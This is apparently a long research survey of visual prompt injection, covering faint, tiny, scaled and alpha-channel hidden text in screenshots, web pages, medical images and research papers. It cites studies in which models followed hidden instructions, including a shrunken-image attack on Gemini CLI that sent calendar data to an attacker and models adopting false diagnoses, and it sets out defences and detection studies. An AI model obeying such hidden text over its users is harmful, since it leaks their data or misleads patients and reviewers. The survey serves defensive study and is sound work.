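The study is less convincing about what people can see. Citing earlier work, Zhang and colleagues call text below about 5% opacity strictly invisible. But black letters at 5% opacity on white have a Weber contrast of about 11%, and people in experiments by Legge and colleagues could read large letters fainter than that. An unsuspecting phone user might well overlook the words, but that depends on attention as well as eyesight.

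Extracting a phrase is also easier than getting an agent to obey it. The clearest sign that an agent obeyed is a single demonstration on AppAgent, a phone agent running on GPT-4o. A faint message told the agent to wait a few seconds before taking its next screenshot, and it did. The delay gave the malicious app time to alter the screenshot file, and a separate flaw then let the researchers run a command on the connected computer. Zhang and colleagues gave no success rate for the whole sequence.

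This attack requires more access than Brave's, because the user must already have installed the malicious app and allowed it to draw over other apps. With the same permission, the app could also place text in the rounded corners of the screen. Users can't see text there, but a screenshot is a full rectangle, so it includes the pixels that the rounded corners cut off. All five agents in the study recognised text placed there.

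### Hidden instructions on real websites

Attackers and website owners already publish hidden instructions for AI systems, mostly in page code. In *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, Khodayari, Zhang and colleagues (2026) searched 1.2 billion web addresses collected in October 2025, along with results from two search engines for internet-connected devices. They confirmed 15,387 injections on 11,722 pages. About 70% were in places a browser never displays, such as comments and the headers that a server sends with a page.

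In January 2026, Khodayari and colleagues checked the injections in displayable parts of pages and found 2,703 hidden and 236 visible. Most of the rest were no longer on their pages. Of the hidden injections, 2,397 used colour or low contrast and 1,358 used tiny type, with many pages combining several methods. Only 20 used zero opacity, the method Brave used in its attack on Opera Neon.

Few of these would threaten an agent that reads only screenshots. The tiny type was at most one pixel in size, well below the 4 to 6 pixels that current models need. The low-contrast group is harder to judge because it includes everything below a contrast ratio of 4.5:1, from letters that match their background exactly, which no model could recover from a screenshot, to grey text that people can read comfortably.

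Around 4,000 of the injections were meant to protect data from reuse, around 3,000 to expose automated visitors, and about 1,500 to improve the reputation of a person, product or website. Few were meant to steal private data. Most of the instructions were crude, and 54 templates accounted for 95% of them.

The injections seldom worked. In 5,200 trials in which 13 models summarised pages, small models followed them 4.2% of the time and closed commercial models 0.6%. The rate reached 8% for small models when they received a page as plain text, but was 0.2% to 1.1% when the format preserved the page's structure. An instruction may be easier to recognise as out of place when the format shows that it came from a comment or a header.

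### What developers report and how they defend agents

Anthropic published the results of attack tests when it released a test version of Claude for Chrome in August 2025. According to PPC Land, it ran 123 test cases covering 29 attack scenarios. Without protections, attackers succeeded in 23.6% of cases, and new protections reduced that to 11.2% when the agent worked autonomously. These rates don't separate text in images from other attacks, so we can't use them to predict how the agent would handle a faint instruction in a screenshot.

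Perplexity added several protections to Comet. According to Evoke Security (2025), these include asking the user to confirm sensitive actions, such as sending email, and showing a notification when the browser detects something suspicious. Perplexity also released BrowseSafe, an open-source detector for injections in web pages. TechTalks' *Vulnerability in Perplexity’s BrowseSafe shows why single models can’t stop prompt injection* (2026) reports that the security company Lasso got past it 36% of the time by encoding the injected instructions in standard ways.

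Removing every invisible element from the text layer would block attacks like the one on Opera Neon, but it would also break some websites. Liao and colleagues point out that many legitimate elements start out transparent and then fade in. Reading only screenshots avoids that problem, but leaves an agent exposed to faint words that appear in the screenshot.

*SnapGuard* (2026) describes a detector for agents that rely on screenshots. The detector increases the contrast in near-white areas (those with a grey level above 240 out of 255), extracts the text and looks for phrases that direct an agent to act. Pure yellow has a grey level of about 226 by the usual formula, so the contrast step might not reveal coloured text like that in Brave's attack on Comet.

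Brave continued to find injection flaws in 2026. In June, PiunikaWeb (2026) reported Brave's findings about Mozilla's Tabstack, which can browse websites by itself, and Cotypist, a writing assistant that runs on the user's own computer. A hijacked Cotypist can do less damage than Tabstack, because it only suggests text and the user must accept each suggestion.

Brave recommends that browsers keep agents separate from ordinary browsing and start them only when the user explicitly asks. Requiring an explicit request would not have stopped the Comet attack, because the user had taken the screenshot and asked the question. Separation could have stopped it, because an agent without access to the user's signed-in accounts would have found no email address to send.

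## What happens with medical images and documents?

In a 2024 experiment, faint or tiny instructions on medical images made two of four models miss cancers about as often as readable instructions did. Words on medical images still easily mislead newer models, but most later tests used text that a viewer could read.

The best-known hidden text in documents is white text in research papers that tells AI reviewers to give a favorable review. It usually reaches a model through the PDF's text layer rather than an image.

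### Cancer images and hidden instructions

In *Prompt injection attacks on vision language models in oncology*, Clusmann, Ferber and colleagues (2025) used one image from each of 18 patients with a malignant lesion. The images were liver scans (CT, MRI and ultrasound), endoscopy pictures, and photographs of melanomas and stained tissue. They asked Claude 3 Opus, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o and Reka Core to describe each image. An injected instruction told the model to report that the organ looked healthy.

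The instruction appeared in the text prompt, in the image, or in an earlier image in the same conversation. Instructions in images were in large high-contrast, small, or low-contrast text. Across 594 attacks, the models missed many more lesions than without an injected instruction.

| Model | Lesions missed, no injection | Lesions missed, with injection |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Opus | 35% | 70% |
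| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 17% | 57% |
| GPT-4o | 22% | 89% |
| Reka Core | 41% | 92% |

These averages include typed instructions, so they don't measure the effect of hidden text. For GPT-4o and Reka Core, small or faint text did about as much harm as large, high-contrast text. For Claude 3 Opus, the miss rate fell from 69% with high contrast to 14% with low contrast, which is below its rate without any injection, so the faint text probably had no effect. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's rate fell from 58% to 33%, still nearly twice its rate without any injection. The experiment doesn't show whether the Claude models failed to read the faint text or read it and ignored it.

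The faint letters were RGB 23 on a background of RGB 6, because scans usually have black backgrounds. The W3C formula gives a contrast ratio of about 1.13:1. In a bright room, reflections could hide the letters completely, but in the dim rooms where radiologists usually work, a person might well see them. Clusmann and colleagues call the faint and tiny versions non-obvious to human observers, but they don't describe testing this with viewers. They did raise the contrast of the faint text in their published figure to keep it readable.

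The tiny letters were probably large enough for a person to read if they looked. The images measured 4457 by 2846 pixels, and under OpenAI's rules for GPT-4o, the service would have shrunk them by a factor of about 3.7. GPT-4o needs letters 5 to 7 pixels tall to read most of them, so if it was reading the small text, the letters must have been around 20 pixels tall or more in the original file.

Two simple defences mostly failed. Reminding the model to follow high ethical standards cut the success rate of attacks on Claude 3.5 Sonnet from 64.8% to 27.8%, but didn't help the other three models. Having a second copy of the model search the image for malicious content didn't help those three either.

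### One misleading word on newer models

All four of those models now have successors. In April 2026, Güler, Kraus and colleagues, in *AI in Dermato-Oncology*, tested Claude Opus 4.7, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4 on close-up images of 26 melanomas and 26 benign moles. They put a small one-word diagnosis in a corner of each image, always the opposite of the laboratory result.

The models were right 58% to 62% of the time without the word, not much better than guessing, and at most 1.9% of the time with it. The word always named the wrong one of two possible diagnoses, so the models must have followed it almost every time.

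Claude Opus 4.7 ignored every fixed command that Zhang, Baroian and colleagues put in legible document images. But a model trained to ignore commands in images may still accept a diagnosis written in the corner of a picture as evidence, because the diagnosis isn't a command. Labels on medical images are usually correct, so it makes sense for a model that can barely tell a melanoma from a mole to rely on them.

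The models' answers also lacked the usual signs of error. When Güler and colleagues asked the same question three times, the models gave the same wrong diagnosis in 98% to 100% of cases. Their stated confidence was, on average, no lower than before, and their descriptions of the patient and lesion changed little.

The same word worked just as well in the file's metadata, which people don't see when they look at the picture. An image file can therefore carry misleading text outside its pixels, much as a PDF can. The researchers used the companies' ordinary web interfaces and couldn't determine how the metadata affected the answer.

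This test was deliberately extreme, since a real attacker would have to know each true diagnosis to reverse it. An attacker who only wanted cancers to go unnoticed could put the same reassuring word on every image. Güler and colleagues describe the word as small and not very prominent, but they didn't test whether people overlooked it.

### Pen marks on tissue slides

Misleading text can appear in medical images without an attacker. Pathologists often write on glass slides, for example to record a tumour's stage. In *A pen mark is all you need*, Clusmann, Schulz and colleagues surveyed five German pathology institutions and found pen marks on 18.1% of slides on average. About two-thirds of the marked slides had readable text.

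Claude 3 Opus, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o were then tested on slides with correct, incorrect or no labels. The models were right 84% to 100% of the time when the label was correct and never when it was incorrect. Accuracy was 9% or less when a prostate cancer slide carried the logo of an invented ovarian cancer centre, or the reverse. Telling the models to look only at the tissue made no significant difference.

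The study shows how a person can read the words in an image and still overlook the problem they cause. A pathologist who knows that a label is out of date will ignore it, and may not expect the model to treat it as correct. The marks were visible to anyone, so the study is not evidence about low-visibility text.

Radiology has had less follow-up. The later medical studies listed in *Coupled or Independent?* (Paul, Shovo and colleagues, 2026) cover surgery, pathology and skin. One finding hints that X-ray models may be especially responsive to text. *Dyslexify* (2025) found that simple classifiers detected added words more easily from the internal values of an X-ray model than from those of a skin-lesion model. This may be because X-rays used in training often contain markers such as "R" for the right side.

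### Cropping can make faint text readable again

Paul and colleagues tested low-contrast text on a system that looks up similar cases before giving a diagnosis. An image encoder finds the five most similar photographs in a reference collection, and a VLM then decides whether the lesion is cancerous. The VLM was either Qwen2.5-VL-7B or LLaVA-Med-7B, both small, older models. The researchers wrote a false diagnosis over the lesion in 344 test photographs.

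The order of two ordinary processing steps, cropping and shrinking, made a large difference to the size of the text that reached the encoder. In the paper's example, the letters were 2.6 pixels tall when the whole photograph was shrunk, but 9.1 pixels tall when it was cropped to the lesion first. The encoder hardly responded to the meaning of text below 6 pixels, which is close to the limit for current VLMs, but responded strongly at 8.

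When the false text indicated a benign lesion, it raised the share of non-cancer cases among the five matches by 37 percentage points with cropping and by 10 without. These similar cases were supposed to be a check on the model, but they and the model were both wrong in 55% of all cases with cropping, compared with 35% without it.

With only two possible diagnoses, two wrong answers are always the same answer. Comparing them can therefore catch only the cases where one of them is right:

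R = (T + M) / (T + M + B)

Here T is the share of cases where only the matches are wrong, M the share where only the model is wrong, and B the share where both are wrong. R, the largest share of faulty cases that the comparison can detect, was 57% without cropping and 29% with it.

The whole system also did worse under attack than the model without the lookup. The system's balanced accuracy with cropping fell from 77.2% to 24.7%, while the model's fell from 74.1% to 38.4%. The gap between cropping and not cropping appeared again on photographs from a hospital in Argentina. But cropping helped when the text was in the margin, because it removed the text before the lookup.

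A separate text detector was a better check. It found 83% of the altered images and wrongly flagged 5% of clean ones. It looks for letters, so it doesn't depend on the text being true.

### Small text in surgical video

Zhang, Qadir and colleagues (2026), in *Prompt injection attacks on vision-language models for surgical decision support*, compared obvious and less obvious text in video. They showed four models ten clips of bleeding, asked whether there was any bleeding, and ran each test three times. The false text said there was no bleeding. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

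| Model | No text | Large overlay | Fake device readout | Small red text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 100 | 57 | 90 | 83 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 100 | 77 | 93 | 87 |
| o4-mini-high | 80 | 50 | 50 | 73 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-32B | 92 | 42 | 58 | 88 |

The small text was a fifth the size of the large overlay, or 1% of the frame's height. That is about 11 pixels in a frame 1,080 pixels tall and 5 in one 480 pixels tall. It harmed every model less than the large overlay did. For o4-mini-high and Qwen, the drop from the first column is one or two answers out of 30, which could easily be chance.

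For o4-mini-high, the fake readout was as damaging as the overlay. It resembled the equipment data surgeons are used to seeing on the screen, so they might overlook it even though it was legible. Zhang and colleagues conclude, plausibly, that watching the display is not a sufficient safeguard, but they didn't ask any surgical team to watch for the text.

### Instructions in research papers

In July 2025, Nikkei reported that 17 papers on the preprint site arXiv contained hidden instructions for AI reviewers. According to The Japan Times, the papers came from 14 universities in eight countries and were mostly in computer science. The instructions were in white text or an extremely small font.

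Lin (2025), in *Hidden Prompts in Manuscripts Exploit AI-Assisted Peer Review*, searched for similar wording on July 7 and found it in 18 papers. Ten had instructions to write only a positive review, three to recommend acceptance, and two to do both. The other three outlined in detail the strengths to praise and the trivial weaknesses to mention. The same searches found nothing on four other preprint sites or in published papers.

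Eighteen is a minimum, because authors could include an instruction in the version they submit for review and remove it before posting the paper publicly. Several papers used identical wording, which suggests that authors copied it from each other.

One author planned to withdraw a paper, while another defended the instruction as a trap for lazy reviewers who use AI against the rules. Lin rejects that defence because a trap wouldn't need to benefit the author. An instruction to review a different paper, for example, would expose the reviewer just as well.

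TechRepublic's *AI Prompts Trick Academics Into Giving Research Only Positive Comments* cites a survey in which about 19% of researchers said they had used a language model in some part of reviewing. In July 2025, Elsevier banned AI in peer review, while Springer Nature and Wiley allowed limited use if reviewers disclosed it.

The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) officially used AI in peer review for its 2026 conference. Every paper received an AI-written review as well as human ones, which guaranteed that a model would process every paper. The AI reviews contained no scores and people still made the final decisions, which limits what a hidden instruction can achieve.

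### The text layer and the page image

As with web pages, software that extracts a PDF's text layer picks up white words on a white page, but an image of the page does not contain them. The Decoder notes that a hidden instruction in one of the papers appears when a reader highlights the text, because the characters are still in the file.

| What the system receives | White text on white | Off-white text on white | Black one-point type |
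|---|---|---|---|
| Text layer | Readable | Readable | Readable |
| Image of the page | Absent | Possibly readable | Too small |
| Scan of a printed page | Absent | Probably lost | Too small |

The last column follows from the size limits. Current Claude models receive a whole A4 page at just under 200 dots per inch. At that resolution, type with capitals 4 to 6 pixels tall is about 2 to 3 points. One-point type would have capitals about 2 pixels tall, so Claude could read it only if somebody sent an enlarged crop.

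A screenshot or scan removes the text layer, so only words in the pixels remain. Off-white letters may be preserved in a screenshot, but a printer may not reproduce them, and a scanner adds noise. If a system runs text recognition on the page image, as Brave suspected Comet of doing with screenshots, it converts any faint words it detects back into text.

Lin recommends comparing the extracted text with the text that recognition software finds in an image of the page. Words that appear only in the extracted text are suspicious. The comparison would catch the white instructions found in 2025, but it would be less useful against faint words inside a figure, because labels in figures are often missing from the extracted text.

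### Effects on AI-written reviews

Hidden instructions can change AI-written reviews considerably. Lin cites an experiment in which injected text raised the average score from 5.34 to 7.99. The paper *ChatGPT* (2025) describes a test of the same kind of attack on 26 rejected conference papers and four commercial models. In that test, carefully written hidden prompts reliably changed the tone of the reviews or disrupted them altogether.

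The reviewer's request also matters. In Lin's test, hidden instructions had no effect when the user explicitly asked the model for critical comments. The author's instruction can have more influence when a reviewer asks only for "a review."

Much of this research used the text layer. *ChatGPT* also describes a study by Keuper that converted 1,000 papers from PDF to plain formatted text before giving them to the models. *Give a Positive Review Only* (2025) and *Publish to Perish* (2025) likewise put white text into PDFs. The results apply to reviewers who upload a PDF to a service that extracts its characters, but they don't show what would happen if the service used only page images.

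*The Emerging AI Paper-Review Arms Race* (2026) describes one experiment that used images. In a benchmark called PaperGuard, changing only the figures altered AI reviewers' scores. This is only indirect evidence about faint text, because an altered figure doesn't necessarily contain words. Authors can also influence AI reviewers without hiding anything. In another experiment the overview cites, rewriting papers without changing their scientific content raised scores by 0.45 points on average.

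### Who places the text and what a mistake costs

| | Medical images | Research papers |
|---|---|---|
| Who could place the text | An intruder, an insider or a colleague with a pen | The author |
| Who should look | A doctor | Reviewers and editors |
| Cost of an error | A missed or delayed diagnosis | An undeserved acceptance |

An author needs no special access, because authors submit the file themselves, but someone attacking a hospital has to alter an image on its way to the model. Clusmann and colleagues suggest this could happen through an unprotected disc from an outside clinic or a malicious browser extension on a doctor's computer.

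Authors also have an obvious motive, and some acted on it in at least 18 papers. Deliberate attacks on medical images have so far mostly been experiments. Models are more likely to be misled by accident, since many slides already have pen marks and someone could give them to a model at any time.

Missing a melanoma can delay a biopsy until the cancer has spread, so even a rare failure matters. A doctor who examines the lesion independently can still catch the mistake, even without noticing the text. In peer review, the hidden instruction works best when the reviewer hasn't read the paper, and that reviewer is the least likely to notice that the praise is undeserved.

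## Does the human reviewer see the same image as the model?

The human reviewer often sees a different image from the one the model receives, even when both start from the same file. The program that displays the image to a person and the service that passes it to a model may each shrink it, crop it, compress it again or fill in its transparent areas. If they do this differently, the reviewer can't tell what the model received by studying the displayed image.

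An attacker can show the reviewer and the model different images by making a picture that changes when software shrinks it or discards its transparency. Everyday processing, such as making thumbnails, also creates unintended differences.

### How shrinking can reveal a pattern

Shrinking an image replaces many pixels with one. The simplest method, nearest-neighbour scaling, copies one pixel from each area and ignores the others. Take this grid of 36 brightness values, where 0 is black and 255 is white:

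```
200  200  200  200  200  200
200   40  200  200  200  200
200  200  200  200  200  200
200  200  200  200  200  200
200  200  200  200   40  200
200  200  200  200  200  200
```

If the software shrinks the grid to a third of its width and height by copying the middle pixel of each three-by-three block, the result is:

```
 40  200
200   40
```

Half of the small picture is dark, although only 2 of the 36 original pixels were. If the software averages each block instead, the two dark squares come out at (8 × 200 + 40) / 9 = 182, barely darker than 200. A person looking at the large picture sees something closer to the average, because the eye blurs tiny specks into their surroundings.

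Other common methods take a weighted average of a few pixels around each sampling point, and these can also ignore most of the image. *Adversarial Preprocessing* (Quiring, Klein and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a row of nine pixels that bilinear scaling reduces to two. The first new pixel is the average of the third and fourth original pixels, and the second is a copy of the seventh, so the other six original pixels have no effect.

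Signal theory explains when this can go wrong. Regular samples capture a pattern reliably only if

f_sample ≥ 2 × f_max

where f_sample is the number of samples per unit of distance and f_max is the highest spatial frequency in the pattern. With fewer samples, a fine pattern can turn into a different, coarser one, an effect called aliasing. It is why a striped shirt can shimmer on video. Quiring and colleagues describe image-scaling attacks as deliberate aliasing, in which the attacker changes mainly the pixels that the software will sample.

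Resizing methods that average every pixel give an attacker much less control, but they can still hide a difference from the model. Two neighbouring pixels of 100 and 100 have the same average as two of 40 and 160, so a visible stripe can vanish. *Certified Interface Aliases* (Cakiroglu, Buxton and colleagues, 2026) used this effect to make pairs of images that looked different to people and had opposite correct answers to the same question, but were bit-for-bit identical after resizing.

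In 17 of the 20 resizing configurations examined, two different images could become identical once resized. Asking the model to look again or reason for longer can't help, because it never receives the detail that distinguishes them. A person might therefore see a detail that changes a picture's meaning and wrongly assume the model had received it.

### From image classifiers to AI assistants

*Seeing is Not Believing* (Xiao, Chen and colleagues, 2019) introduced image-scaling attacks with a picture of a sheep. The picture was 672 by 224 pixels, and the classifier's software shrank it to 224 by 224. The smaller version showed a wolf, and the classifier labelled it as one.

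The researchers then tested cloud services from Microsoft, Baidu, Aliyun and Tencent, after working out each service's resizing rules by sending it test images. They altered 935 pictures of other things so that each would show a sheep when shrunk. Baidu's, Aliyun's and Tencent's services labelled every one as a sheep or goat. Microsoft's service tagged more than 60% of them as sheep with a confidence above 0.9. When the paper came out, Baidu, Aliyun and Tencent had confirmed the problem and were working on fixes, while Microsoft had acknowledged it and was discussing solutions.

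The attack works poorly when the image hardly shrinks, because there are too few unused pixels to conceal the change. Hiding a dark picture in a bright one leaves visible dots, and cropping or filtering the image before shrinking it can spoil the effect. Classifiers in 2019 usually took images only 200 to 300 pixels wide, so even an ordinary photograph shrank a lot. Current Claude models accept much larger images, so a 4:3 picture would have to be about 6,600 pixels wide for the service to shrink it to a third of its width.

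Trail of Bits' *Weaponizing image scaling against production AI systems* (August 2025) describes a prompt injection attack on Gemini CLI, Google's command-line tool for Gemini. A user uploaded a picture that looked harmless at full size, but the shrunken copy the model received contained readable instructions. The model followed them and sent data from the user's Google Calendar to the attacker's email address.

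Two weaknesses made this possible. Gemini CLI didn't show the user the smaller image that the model received, so the user couldn't see the instructions that shrinking had revealed. Its connection to Zapier, a service that links different apps, was also set to approve every action automatically, which let the model act on the instructions without asking the user.

Trail of Bits also demonstrated scaling attacks on Gemini's website and programming interface, Vertex AI Studio (Google's site for developers), Google Assistant on an Android phone, and Genspark, an AI assistant from another company. Vertex AI Studio did show users a preview, but of the full-size original instead of the copy the model received. That may be worse than no preview, since a careful user could check it and feel reassured.

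The post gives no success rates and doesn't name the Gemini versions or say how Google and Genspark responded. It is good evidence that the attack could work on real products in 2025, but it doesn't show how reliably. *Chameleon* (2025), which targeted Gemini 2.5 Flash, reports a success rate of 84.5% with a program that kept adjusting the image in response to the model's answers, compared with an average of 32.1% for fixed attacks.

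### Newer tests of shrinking

The attack's success depends heavily on how much the image is shrunk. In 2026, *Scale-Induced Semantic Shift in Visual Prompt Injection Against VLMs and Web Agents* tested 300 generated scenes with commands hidden in their coarse light and dark areas, much like the hidden words that models missed in SemVink. An attack counted as successful if a model did not report the command in the 512-pixel image but reported it in a smaller copy.

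| Width and height of the smaller copy | Average success rate |
|---|---|
| 64 pixels | 58.75% |
| 128 pixels | 17.68% |
| 224 pixels | 6.85% |
| 336 pixels | 5.60% |

The averages cover GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Qwen3.5-Plus and Gemini 3 Flash. None of the major services' published rules would shrink a 512-pixel image to 64 pixels, so the highest rate matters mainly for software that sends thumbnails to a model, perhaps to save money. The test compared what a model reported at two image sizes. It did not compare what a model saw with what a person saw, and a person might well have read some of the commands in the large version.

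The agents rarely acted on the commands. On test web pages with these pictures, Gemini 3 Flash took a relevant harmful action in 4.00% of cases, compared with 2.33% in the baseline condition, and GPT-4o did so in 3.67%, compared with 1.67%. If each figure covers all 300 scenes, the increases are five cases for Gemini 3 Flash and six for GPT-4o, which could easily be chance.

The same researchers built ScaleGuard, a detector for images whose text changes with size. It compares a 512-pixel image with nine smaller copies and rejects the image if text appears consistently in the copies but not in the original. ScaleGuard reduced the attack's success rate from 61.4% to 24.3% on 70 images and rejected none of 70 clean ones. When the researchers trained the attack to evade it, it still cut the success rate from 42.5% to 15.0% on a separate set of 40 images. Blurring the image or compressing it as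 a JPEG made almost no difference.

That is hard to detect because the hidden pattern is part of the scene's large shapes. Attacks that depend on sampling particular pixels leave clearer traces. *On the Detection of Image-Scaling Attacks in Machine Learning* (Quiring, Müller and Rieck, 2023) reports reliable detection when such an attack replaces the whole shrunken picture, even if the attacker knows about the detector. The paper also reports strong results when the attack changes only a small part of the picture, which is closer to what a hidden line of text would do.

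A service can avoid the problem by not shrinking images. Trail of Bits recommends limiting upload dimensions instead. OpenAI's default setting for GPT-6 Luna and GPT-6.1 Sol works roughly this way, and according to Vohra and Xu, developers can have Anthropic's service reject oversized images too.

### Transparent images

Some image formats, including PNG, store an opacity for each pixel as well as a colour. The opacities form the alpha channel. A program that displays the image has to combine each partly transparent pixel with a background:

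displayed colour = A × I + (1 − A) × B

where A is the opacity from 0 to 1, I is the stored colour and B is the background colour. The result depends on the program, because programs use different backgrounds. Software that prepares images for a model may skip this step entirely and keep only the stored colours.

The table shows the outcome for one black pixel with an opacity of 10%.

| What the software does | Resulting brightness, 0 to 255 |
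|---|---|
| Puts it on white, as web browsers usually do | 230 |
| Puts it on mid-grey, as Preview on a Mac does | 135 |
| Puts it on dark grey, as Photos in Windows 10 does | 58 |
| Discards the opacity | 0 |

A browser displays a mostly transparent black pixel on a white background as pale grey, but a model whose software discards the opacity gets a black pixel. By varying the colours and opacities across an image, an attacker can make one file show a person one picture and the model another. Early demonstrations appeared in *Transparency Attacks* (2024) and *Exploiting Alpha Transparency In Language And Vision-Based AI Systems* (2024). In the second paper, GPT-4 Vision described a falling stock chart when the viewer saw a rising one.

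*AlphaDog* (Xia and Chen, 2025) reports the largest test. Of the 80 open-source vision models and 20 cloud services examined, 98 discarded the alpha channel. Of the other two, Google's Bard put the image on a black background and Google's Cloud Vision put it on a white one. In one example, people saw a speed limit of 20 on a road sign and ChatGPT-4 read 75.

The attack worked every time on systems that accepted the image format, across 6,500 attack images. The models received a clear picture of whatever the attacker had chosen and only had to recognise it correctly, which makes the perfect score less surprising. Most of the 100 models were older image classifiers and object detectors, and the test did not measure whether a chatbot would obey a hidden instruction.

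Xia and Chen also showed attack images to 20 people, all of whom identified the harmless picture and noticed nothing odd. That is better evidence than most studies of hidden text provide, but the group was small. Even if one person in eight would notice a problem, there is about a 7% chance that none of the 20 would.

The evidence is weaker for grey backgrounds. Xia and Chen called the images stealthy on these backgrounds because the mean squared difference between the intended picture and the displayed one stayed below 0.08, on a scale where black is 0 and white is 1. But 0.08 corresponds to a typical difference of 28% of the range from black to white, which can be easy to see. Opening a suspicious file in a program with a different background is therefore a useful check.

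The method can only disguise grey areas, because a single opacity applies to a pixel's red, green and blue values alike. Someone could still use it to hide ordinary black text. Google, Amazon and Microsoft told Xia and Chen that they were working on the problem, so services may have since changed how they handle transparency. Developers can remove the difference by combining the image with one fixed background, then giving that flattened version to both the reviewer and the model.

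### Differences that nobody intended

Ordinary software causes the same kind of mismatch without an attacker. Websites, messaging services and social media often shrink uploaded pictures (TU Braunschweig, 2020). A reviewer might see a screenshot 1,920 pixels wide as a thumbnail 300 pixels wide, while the model may receive it at full size. Capital letters 12 pixels tall in the screenshot are less than 2 pixels tall in the thumbnail, too small to recognise.

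Previews can also leave out part of the picture. A square thumbnail cut from the middle of a 1920 by 1080 screenshot omits the 420 pixels nearest each side edge, which together make up 44% of the image. A reviewer who sees only the thumbnail will miss any text in those areas.

If a messaging app heavily compresses the reviewer's copy, faint letters may disappear from it but remain in the file that the model receives. The reverse can happen if the software that calls the model compresses the image to meet a size limit. To meet such a limit in their tests of real photographs, Vohra and Xu converted 89 files larger than 20 megabytes to high-quality JPEGs.

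When an agent zooms in, there is more than one image to check. With the tiles that Vohra and Xu tested, a model could receive an overview and nine tiles for a single question. If the model chooses which region to enlarge, nobody can know in advance which one it will be. Text that is too small to read in the overview may be readable in an enlarged crop, so a reviewer who checks only the overview may miss it.

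### Showing the reviewer what the model receives

Trail of Bits recommends that whenever software transforms an image, it should show the user a preview of what the model will receive, even in command-line tools. A preview would have exposed the instructions in the Gemini CLI attack, because they were readable in the shrunken copy. It can also remove differences caused by transparency, cropping and recompression, but only if the software takes it after the last change to the pixels. An agent would have to record every crop as well as the first image.

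The preview must also reach the reviewer's screen unchanged. Xiao and colleagues found that their sheep picture could deceive people viewing it in a web browser too, because browsers shrink pictures to fit a page. The safest display shows each image pixel as one screen pixel or as a block of identical ones, though the reviewer may then have to scroll.

Only the company that runs a service can be sure of showing a reviewer the exact pixels the model receives, because outsiders don't always know how the service resizes images. Developers can get close by flattening the image, shrinking it below the service's limits, saving it in a lossless format, and giving the same file to the reviewer and the service. The service then shouldn't need to resize it. Shrinking the image loses some detail, and the method works only if the service makes no other changes.

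Even a perfect preview guarantees only that the person and the model get the same pixel values. Off-white letters on white are just as faint in the preview, and a legible line in a cluttered corner is still easy to overlook. An attacker who expects the user to check a preview could hide text that appears only when the image is shrunk and is still faint then.

For this reason, Trail of Bits considers a preview less important than limiting what text in an image can make a model do. It advises never letting such text trigger a sensitive action without the user's explicit confirmation. In the calendar attack, the user could have stopped the email to a stranger without seeing the hidden text, had they been asked to approve it.

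## Can people catch hidden text by looking?

People can usually find hidden text if they know it is there and the letters are large. In one 2025 experiment, four viewers who searched for hidden words read 96% to 98% of them. There is almost no evidence on whether unsuspecting people notice faint or tiny instructions, but research on visual inspection suggests they would miss many.

### Claims that nobody tested on viewers

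Papers on hidden-text attacks often call the text imperceptible without testing whether people notice it. Zhu says the faint text on pet photographs is covert enough to evade human detection, but supports this only with a cap on pixel changes and a personal impression of a sample picture. Nagaraja and colleagues call their instructions inconspicuous to human observers, but they measured only attack success and mean squared error (the average squared change in pixel values).

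Mean squared error, like other scores for a whole image, can be low even when anyone could read the text. If the letters cover 1% of a picture and differ from the background by 20 units, the error is 0.01 × 20² = 4. Changing every pixel by 2 units, which nobody would notice, gives the same error.

Cheng and colleagues tested off-white letters, and Clusmann and colleagues put faint text on medical scans. People may well overlook some of this text, but a high attack success rate in these papers, too, shows only that the model followed the text, not whether people would notice it.

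### Side-by-side comparisons

*MIRAGE* reports a test in which thirty participants each saw ten pairs of web page screenshots and chose the one in each pair that looked malicious. One screenshot contained the paper's own attack, which alters a picture without adding words, and the other contained a rival attack. Two of the rivals were instructions written plainly on the page. Participants picked one of these in 54 of 60 pairs and the other in 59 of 60. They picked EIA, the attack whose text Liao and colleagues had called slightly visible, in 58 of 60.

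These rates are too high to use as detection rates. Participants had to choose one screenshot, so someone who noticed nothing would still pick the rival half the time. If c is the share of pairs in which people picked the rival, and those who noticed nothing guessed at random, the share who noticed it is

d = 2c − 1

For 54 of 60 pairs, c is 90% and d is 80%. Even that is generous, because no pair included a clean page and a real user has no second copy to compare. (The paper also says participants flagged its own attack only 8 times, but its table adds up to 22 out of 300.)

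*AUV-Fusion* (2025) used a better test of whether a change is visible. It showed 100 volunteers 50 pairs of pictures from shopping sites, each with an original and an altered version. A score near 50% would mean people couldn't tell them apart. The alterations were pixel changes instead of text, but the same test would work for faint letters. To find out what people notice in ordinary use, a researcher would have to show single images, most of them unaltered, to people busy with another task.

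### Viewers with and without a warning

The most useful detection study is Li, Zhou and colleagues' *When Harmful Content Gets Camouflaged* (2025). They hid words in pictures by arranging objects into letters, composing a scene so that its parts suggested letters, or darkening letter-shaped areas. They paired each picture with a caption to make a post that was harmful only if a reader combined the caption with the hidden word.

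The researchers asked 114 people whether such posts were harmful, without mentioning hidden words. They separately told four people to search 300 posts each for hidden words and report them.

| How the word was hidden | Judged harmful, on phones | Judged harmful, on computers | Words read by people who searched |
|---|---|---|---|
| Objects arranged as letters | 70% | 68% | 97% |
| Parts of a scene that suggest letters | 71% | 64% | 96% |
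| Letter-shaped darkening | 89% | 68% | 98% |

On computers, people who had no warning failed to recognise about a third of the posts as harmful. The gap between them and the people who searched suggests a warning helps a lot, but it doesn't measure the benefit exactly, because the two groups had different tasks. Someone could read the word and still consider the post acceptable, or call it harmful without having seen the word.

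Several features of the test made the words easier to find than a typical hidden instruction. The letters were large and bold, and the researchers had discarded pictures with illegible letters. A sentence with a missing word ran along the top or bottom of the picture and prompted viewers to look for that word, a clue that an attacker wouldn't provide.

The results for unwarned viewers are also imprecise. Only 17 people used computers, and the test had just two posts of each kind. All the posts were harmful, so someone who called every post harmful would have scored 100%, and we can't tell how many false alarms these viewers would raise.

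A general warning about content can change what people notice. *What the Eyes See, the LLMs Miss* (2026) tested whether people recognise harmful messages in text with altered typography. Participants knew that the study involved harmful language, which the paper acknowledges may have primed them to find it. The researchers also ran surveys with the same warning but only harmless text. This is a good way to measure false alarms, and studies of hidden instructions need a similar control.

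### Rare targets and distracted viewers

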